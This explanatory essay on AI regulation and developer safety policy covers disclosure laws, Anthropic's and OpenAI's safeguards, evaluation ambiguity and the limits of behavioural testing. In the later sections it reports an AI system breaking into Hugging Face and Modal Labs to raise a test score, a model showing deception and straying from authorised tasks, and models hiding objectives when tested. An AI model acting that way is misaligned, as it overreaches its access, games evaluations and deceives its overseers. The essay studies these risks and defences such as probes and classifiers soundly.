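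Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that policymakers should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks". Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, because a precaution is worth only the harm it prevents. But researchers can always study it further, so a government that waits to understand it needs to know how much evidence is enough. Casado doesn't specify this, so opponents of a measure could always ask for more evidence.

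Casper and colleagues made a similar complaint about Bommasani's proposals, which included drawing up lists of risks and possible responses. They pointed out that other researchers had already compiled a large database of AI risks, and that nobody had said what a satisfactory list would look like. They also criticised the article for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect. Those ties are a reason to check the argument, but they don't make it wrong.

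In July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors made more specific proposals. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies tell the public more about their safety practices, track harm after release and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They also favoured deciding in advance how to respond to particular evidence, which lets people agree on a response even if they disagree about whether the evidence will ever appear.

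#### Can anyone estimate the risk of catastrophe?

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote both of Bommasani's articles, and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact partly from physics. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that for an AI catastrophe, "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They have also argued that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on estimates that reasonable people can reject.

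Forecasters disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. Both groups could be badly wrong, and neither has a track record on events of this kind.

Still, some decisions don't depend on which estimate is right. A measure with an action threshold of 1 in 1,000 would be justified under either estimate, but one with a threshold of 1 in 100 would be justified only under the experts'. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against a moratorium on AI development than against a duty to report accidents. They favour policies that would be useful even if the risk of catastrophe were negligible.

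### Disclosure before limits

Casper and colleagues think a government that relies only on existing evidence will systematically neglect some risks. For example, researchers can easily test whether a language model makes openly prejudiced statements, and developers can train it not to. The model may still associate different groups of people with certain qualities in subtler ways that are harder to measure. A 2022 review of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that they expressed values such as performance far more often than ethical principles or users' rights. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the researchers.

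These influences probably cause researchers to miss some harms, but don't show how large those harms are. Researchers also have some incentive to find harms, since finding alarming behaviour in a well-known model usually gets them more attention than finding nothing.

Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to adopt process regulation, which would produce the missing evidence.

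They proposed 15 aims and checked how far seven governments had met them by February 2025. The table groups the aims by purpose and shows how many the European Union and the United States had fully met.

| Purpose | Aims | Met by the EU | Met by the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public expertise | A government institute to study risks and test systems | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Basic facts | Registration of advanced systems; records of their intended uses and scale, computing power, security and shutdown procedures | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
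| Risk assessment | Assessments by the developer and by outsiders; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Accountability | Access to records for officials and, with sensitive parts removed, the public; courts able to compare developers' records; protection for whistleblowers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Tracing harm | Labels on AI-generated content; incident reports | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

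Casper and colleagues answer the objection that the rules would burden developers. They reply that most of the rules would be much less burdensome than limits on conduct, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list, including risk assessments.

One objection to disclosure by AI companies is that it will lead to stricter rules later. Supporters of disclosure accept that it might, but only if the information persuades policymakers that such rules are needed. This is a good answer if officials interpret the information sensibly, but it is less reassuring to a company that expects them to overreact to one frightening test result.

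The distinction also helps resolve the dispute over computing thresholds. A law that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power will include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. These mistakes could be serious if the law bans the models it covers, but if it only requires developers to register them, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork.

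### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock also want disclosure, but mainly to prepare governments for later decisions. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend generously on expert staff, secure ways to share information, independent audits and government testing of models. They would let an agency define which models count as advanced, since it can update the definition faster than a legislature.

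The main argument for building expertise before regulating is that governments are bad at predicting technology but also slow to learn about it. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made largely obsolete. But recruiting specialists and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. Starting that work now keeps the government's options open while it learns, which makes this approach more convincing than simply waiting.

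Winter and Bullock go too far when they say governments should spend almost unlimited money and political effort on keeping their options open. They calculate that a 5 per cent chance of improving the transition to transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) would justify the cost a thousand times over. The same reasoning would support almost any AI policy with a small chance of helping, so governments can't use it to choose between them. Winter and Bullock also assess harm to innovation separately, which would rule out many rival policies.

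*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), by an engineer writing as prof serious, recommends concentrating on watching for harm and reacting quickly. It warns that restrictions based on speculation may prevent the experiments that could show whether they are needed. Engineers may also build the restrictions into technical systems, where they are hard to remove even after the law changes. Established companies may welcome restrictions because they can afford to comply and new competitors can't.

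The essay proposes an observatory with access to data and to reports of incidents and near misses, and with a direct link to bodies that can order changes or restrict a use. Under this proposal, test results and near misses could justify action before there are casualties.

### Could officials react in time?

Governments have reacted quickly when they already had the information and the power to act. California, for example, was able to suspend Cruise's driverless cars about three weeks after a 2023 accident because the company needed permits to operate.

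Governments take much longer when they have to create rules first. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the request, they had published only one of the standards, according to that month's update of the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025).

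A demonstrated harm does not guarantee a quick response either. DeepNude, an early app that made fake nude images of real women, appeared in 2019. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) announced in June 2026 that members had approved a ban on such apps. The ban took effect that December, more than seven years after DeepNude appeared, although some European countries had acted earlier under their own laws.

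Governments can therefore react fast only if they pass some laws before the danger is demonstrated. The observatory would need a legal right to see companies' data, and someone would need the power to act on its warnings. The proposal to watch and react thus requires much of the same early legislation that Casper and colleagues, and Winter and Bullock, want.

Even a well-prepared regulator can't undo every mistake. A developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs only on the developer's computers, but nobody can recall every copy of a model that people have downloaded. A single biological attack might also do enormous damage without any smaller incidents beforehand to give warning. In these cases officials have to rely on evidence gathered before a model's release, and may need to delay the release to get it.

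### How cheap is disclosure?

Supporters of disclosure often describe its cost as negligible. Winter and Bullock say that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months, and that no AI company covered by the rule objected to the basic idea when the government consulted them. The email would have cost less than the testing and security work it described, which companies would also have had to do. Winter and Bullock favour these rules and give no independent estimate of their cost.

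The direct cost would still probably be small compared with the possible harm. Suppose ten large developers each spent $10 million a year on compliance. The $100 million total would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. That is a small reduction, though nobody knows whether disclosure would achieve it.

The indirect drawbacks are harder to estimate. Published safety reports could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Companies may also avoid looking for dangers they would have to disclose, just as tobacco companies avoided certain research. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers already advise businesses to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because opponents could use the documents in court. They argue that compulsory records would remove the temptation to leave dangers unrecorded, but a company could still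 run fewer tests. Outside assessments would help prevent this, though they cost more and may delay a release.

Process rules can also become expensive when they cover many organisations. The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems mostly concern process, such as managing risks, keeping records and making sure people can oversee the system. They apply to a wide range of uses, including hiring and education. The EU has postponed the requirements, partly because the standards meant to support them were missing, which left companies unsure how to comply. The case for low-cost disclosure is strongest when a few very large developers report a limited set of facts.

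### What evidence do companies give regulators?

Compulsory disclosure would be less useful if companies already gave regulators good evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations related to AI. The study used a language model to find every source the comments cited, and checked the model's results against comments labelled by hand.

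Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Only individuals cited less than businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38 per cent when universities cited theirs.

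Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses' behaviour conflicts with their calls for evidence-based policy, and that these calls may be a delaying tactic. The figures don't establish a motive. The study grouped many kinds of businesses together, and those that cited little may not be the ones that demanded more evidence. Citation counts also don't measure the quality of a source or the value of a company's first-hand knowledge. In addition, the study excluded very short comments.

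The study does show that voluntary comments are a poor way to learn what companies know. They have the best access to data about their own systems, but their comments relied mostly on websites. A regulator who wants unpublished test results or accident records will usually have to require them.

### What governments have enacted

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by three of Bommasani's later co-authors. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which kept many of the earlier bill's disclosure requirements but dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

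| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks; developers report serious incidents; some employees get whistleblower protection |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers register and publish safety frameworks; developers report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
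| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Documentation for all models; risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 and August 2028 | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight |

The New York law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue, so the fine alone may not be enough to make it reveal something embarrassing.

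New York's reporting rules also have gaps. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. This may encourage companies to include sensitive details, but it prevents outside researchers from learning from the reports. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, so developers would not have to report an escape that hurt nobody under that heading. Such near misses can be the best warning of a disaster, as damaged seals on earlier shuttle flights were before Challenger.

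In Europe, the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that on 29 June national governments gave final approval to changes to the act. These changes delayed the rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring, and by a year for AI built into products that the EU already regulates.

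Raposo (2026), who considers the act too demanding, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time. The extra time will be useful if the standards bodies finish their work, but it does not make the requirements easier to meet. The rules for general-purpose models have gone ahead with a code of practice instead, so regulation does not always have to wait for formal standards.

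### When could a government block a model?

None of the three state laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which by April 2026 had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. They say a company could probably have released a similarly capable model to the public without warning and without breaking any law, even though this might have caused serious harm.

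In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the bill would require audits and transparency reports from leading developers and override some state laws on advanced AI.

In October, *Politico* published a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case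 in a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model.

This would be a high standard of proof. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or independent evaluators. In the benzene case, by contrast, the workplace regulator did not have to show that the danger was imminent, and judges had to accept its factual findings if substantial evidence supported them.

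The word "imminent" could exclude some of the most important risks. Suppose evaluators found a 10 per cent chance that a model would help someone kill 10,000 people within five years. The expected loss would be 1,000 deaths, 20 times the number in the bill, but a judge might reasonably decide that the danger was not imminent. If the developer then let people download the model, nobody could block it afterwards.

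The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objects that the bill does not tell the court to consider how leaving the model unblocked might harm the public. A court that weighs only the harm from blocking a model will tend not to block it.

There is a serious argument for involving a court, because blocking a widely used model would be costly and officials could misuse the power to punish a company they disliked. Hashim, who opposes the bill, thinks Anthropic wrote it partly because the government had already targeted the company. An independent judge would be a useful safeguard, but the judge could weigh the risk of blocking a safe model against the risk of leaving a dangerous one in use. The judge could then order a short, reviewable suspension while evaluators tested the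 model, which needs less evidence than a permanent ban.

The bill's critics also worry about the evidence that would reach the court. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the companies they assessed could pay them. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department could not set standards for them, so only Congress could correct the problem. Hashim does think the bill's provisions on companies' security and on models that escape control are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

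Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson calling the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it.

State laws matter to this dispute because they are the main source of compulsory disclosure in the United States. An earlier draft of Obernolte and Trahan's proposals would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that campaigners were still contesting federal attempts to override these laws. Meanwhile, New York is preparing to enforce its law. It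 opened registration for developers on 10 November, and its attorney general announced an AI unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

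## What do AI developers do when tests are inconclusive?

US state laws make large AI developers publish safety frameworks but let the developers decide most of what the frameworks require. The frameworks usually rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will need stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

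One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to "significantly assist" people with only a basic scientific education in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean helping novices make a weapon. Developers instead use substitutes whose results are often hard to interpret, such as questions about laboratory work, planning tasks, and sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model (*red-teaming*).

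### Must danger be shown or ruled out?

Suppose a developer considers a danger shown when its probability is at least 90 per cent, and ruled out when its probability is below 5 per cent. After testing a new model, it puts the probability at 30 per cent. The developer will release the model without added safeguards if its rule is to add them once danger is shown, but with them if its rule is to add them unless danger is ruled out. The two rules lead to opposite decisions for every probability between 5 and 90 per cent.

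In May 2025, Anthropic explained that its policy required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, and also if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it. Sweden's 1973 chemicals law took a similar approach by making manufacturers prove that suspected substances were safe. Unlike those manufacturers, Anthropic also judged whether it had met the standard.

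### The release of Claude Opus 4

In February 2025 Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the weapons threshold to release under its ordinary protections. But the model had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, so the company began preparing its next set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for its next most advanced model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company started early because it wanted the protections to be ready before it needed them and expected to have to improve them with practice.

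That next model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. It did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the substitute tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Its behaviour in expert red-teaming was more worrying, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. It was also better at using tools and at tasks with many steps.

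None of this showed that a novice could make a weapon with Claude Opus 4's help. Anthropic said it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and adopted it as a precaution. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, had improved less and kept the ordinary protections.

#### What the precaution involved

To prevent misuse, Anthropic added *classifiers*, separate AI models that read what users ask and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find such jailbreaks, checked conversations afterwards for harm, and planned to fix weaknesses within days or weeks.

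The company did not aim to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula for sarin. The experts it consulted thought AI would add to the danger mostly by helping repeatedly with a long, difficult project.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic required two people to authorise access to the weights and began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. For example, if the weights filled one terabyte, copying them out at 10 megabits a second would take more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. These controls had to be in place before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous, because nobody can take back a stolen copy.

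The precaution had modest drawbacks. The classifiers blocked some legitimate requests and used a moderate amount of extra computing power, but Anthropic could exempt users it had vetted. It could also remove or relax the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Because Anthropic had started building the safeguards early, it did not have to choose between releasing the model unprotected and delaying the release until they were ready.

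Anthropic set no date for deciding whether Opus 4 had needed ASL-3 protections, and more capable models soon made the question less important. In February 2026 the company was still improving those protections, and it committed to keeping at least that level for models that reached its chemical and biological thresholds.

#### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI faced similar uncertainty two months after Anthropic. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for models with "High" biological capability, which could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High anyway. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitored conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picked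 out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the answers were dangerous.

Both companies were therefore willing to act on a danger they had not shown to exist. But their safeguards let them keep selling the models, so the precaution cost much less than cancelling a release would have. These decisions are poor evidence of what either company would do if the only adequate precaution were to stop.

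### The zone of ambiguity

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a complete rewrite of its policy. Anthropic (2026) reported that the old policy's thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. For biological weapons, it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

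A test that worked well while models were failing it becomes almost useless once nearly all of them pass, and developers then need a harder one. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a quick test is so easy that 99 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of harmless ones pass it. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2 per cent, which is reassuring. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 22 per cent.

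Harder tests take longer. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a biology laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This is an example of the evidence dilemma. A slow trial can still be useful if it finds danger, because a newer model will probably be at least as capable as the one tested. Anthropic's default required ruling out danger, and slow trials are much less useful for that because a reassuring result may not apply to the newer model.

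Anthropic had the same difficulty with a threshold for AI research. Its old policy required a detailed argument about the risks once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this. But Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy page that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that safety would not depend on those judgements alone.

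#### Why precaution did not persuade others

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it repeatedly had to say that a model might have crossed one. That was enough for Anthropic to adopt safeguards itself, but it concluded that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. It also blamed a political climate that favoured competition and growth over regulation.

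The ambiguity explains less than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic had found ASL-3 feasible at a reasonable cost, and the possible harm was enormous. If those facts justified the safeguards for Claude without proof, they also justified asking other developers to adopt similar ones for equally capable models. Much more expensive measures, such as an industry-wide pause, require stronger evidence. Governments that wanted proof before requiring even classifiers had a different default from Anthropic's, and a better laboratory trial might not have changed their minds.

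### Did competition loosen the commitments?

The old policy implied that Anthropic would stop developing or releasing models if it could not keep the risk acceptably low. The February version removed this commitment and divided safety measures into those Anthropic would take whatever its competitors did and those it recommended for the whole industry. Protection of model weights against theft by governments moved into the second group.

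Critics had already accused Anthropic of retreating. When Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* noted that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It had since described the abilities that would require ASL-4, but not the detailed tests it had also promised for early warning signs. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that its board had to approve any changes. Eight days before Opus 4's release, the company had also narrowed ASL-3 security so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

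A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told Obsolete in early 2024 that voluntary commitments would work only until companies came close to human-level AI, when competition would take over. Anthropic's explanation in 2026 partly supports this prediction. The company argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that no single company could provide some protections. The RAND Corporation had judged that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

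Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they point out that the old promise had always let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without similar safeguards. They eventually concluded that openly dropping a promise was better than leaving one in place that the company would not keep.

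The old rule also gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force the company to pause. The new policy tries to reduce this incentive by relying more on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on the overall risk every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals. Outsiders review the reports only in certain circumstances, so the company still mostly assesses itself.

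METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's first attempt, in the February 2026 report, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was weak evidence because of its sample size, questions and framing. METR also objected that AI might substantially speed up research before it could automate all of that work.

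The critics are right that Anthropic loosened its commitments, and the company cited competition as a reason. It kept the safeguards it had already found practical and gave up the promise that might have required it to stop. In its April update, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company has that freedom, and it does not replace a commitment.

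### How fast is too fast?

Anthropic's new policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. This matters because models that help build their successors could leave people less time to test each one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force from July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

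In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above 2 plausible.

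METR then spent eleven weeks investigating inside the company, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The table shows its main results, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| METR's estimate | Rate of progress compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
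|---|---|
| Anthropic's test scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's test scores, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Test scores with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it could publish its main conclusions about risk.

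The measurements neither show that progress has doubled nor rule it out, so the answer again depends on the default. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. If Anthropic had treated this doubt as it treated the doubt about Opus 4, it would have declared the threshold met in August. Instead, it seems to have relied on an estimate that fell just short of the threshold.

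In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than observations of current models. Four days earlier, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, had argued that the company had already crossed the threshold.

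Acting on expected progress is sensible when the danger could grow faster than anyone can measure it. A developer that waited for a full year of doubled progress would learn about the change after most of it had happened. But a forecast also gives the company more freedom over when to declare a threshold met. The declaration had limited consequences, since reaching this threshold under the February version of the policy committed Anthropic only to pursuing the relevant goals on its public list.

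### Stopping and slowing in 2026

Some events in 2026 were much less ambiguous, and developers responded to them more firmly. In July an AI system broke into the technology companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced his company to pause model training.

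Two months later OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, Reuters reported on 28 September. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a finished model is expensive, so the case shows that a company will sometimes accept a substantial loss when its tests find a fault. It does not show what OpenAI would have done if the results had been unclear.

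On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This latest delay did not follow a failed test or an incident. Amodei explained that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

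Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that Anthropic is delaying a training run without stopping its research, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The project's estimates for waiting periods are larger:

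| Measure | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes as a legal rule | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures come from a model of a process that nobody has seen, and they assume that developers keep to the waiting periods throughout. Lifland's group also favours a much longer pause, with an international agreement to slow AI development. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

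The estimate of two to three days suggests that the delay gives society little extra time to prepare, but Amodei mainly wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, which the estimate does not measure. The value of a delay can depend more on whether engineers finish that work than on how long it lasts. Anthropic has not said what result would allow training to begin, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay has succeeded. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar criticism of the company's earlier temporary changes of pace. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that companies should use the time to put serious controls in place.

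### What tests cannot rule out

Better alignment tests would help Anthropic decide when to resume, but tests of a model's behaviour may be unable to rule out some dangers. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that developers and governments now rely on such tests for claims the tests cannot support. A model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested will have the same test record as a model with no hidden objective.

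More testing doesn't solve this. If half of the models with a hidden objective recognise every test and behave perfectly, even a million tests of the same kind will catch only the other half. By contrast, long test runs of aircraft software add a little evidence with every hour if the conditions are realistic.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for more limited claims. The tests can measure bias, or show that a model has a dangerous ability, since a model cannot demonstrate an ability it lacks. They are weakest at showing that something is absent, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive. A rule that requires developers to prove the absence of danger depends on this kind of evidence, so as models become better at recognising tests, a developer that follows the rule strictly may have to keep its safeguards permanently.

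#### Looking inside the model

The alternative is to examine the model's internal workings. Seth and Sankarapu propose combining three kinds of evidence:

- A *linear probe* is a simple statistical test that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity, for example one that appears when it is being deceptive.
- In *activation patching*, researchers change part of that activity and see whether the behaviour changes, which helps to show whether the pattern is a cause or a by-product.
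- Comparing the model before and after safety training can show whether the training produced the pattern.

Some evidence suggests that such methods work. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. The teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data did better than a team without that access. In another experiment, linear probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

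Even at that accuracy, most of the responses the probe flags in everyday use could be false alarms. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, the probe would flag about 1,100 of every 100,000 responses, and only about 100 of those would be deceptive. The flags would still help researchers choose which responses to investigate. A bigger problem, and another form of the extrapolator's circle, is that researchers usually need known examples of deception to build a probe, and a model's real deception might look different inside the model.

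Developers could also train a model to pass the new checks without making it safer. Seth and Sankarapu think the most serious objection is that internal evidence might give false confidence, just as behavioural tests can. They answer that three different methods are unlikely to mislead in the same direction. That is probably true of accidental errors, but it is less likely to hold if a developer trains the model against all three. Separately written computer programs also turned out to share more mistakes than their designers had hoped.

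Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a voluntary trial. An independent body would set the minimum standards in advance, and an outside evaluator would repeat the developer's analysis on secure hardware but could not copy the model. The evaluator would publish the result even if the analysis failed. Seth and Sankarapu think evaluators can already run probes and some smaller patching experiments this way on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. For the largest models, secure hardware cannot yet run the full set of checks at a reasonable cost, and developers may refuse to share the earlier versions needed for comparison. If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to stop asking developers for assurances that nobody can verify.
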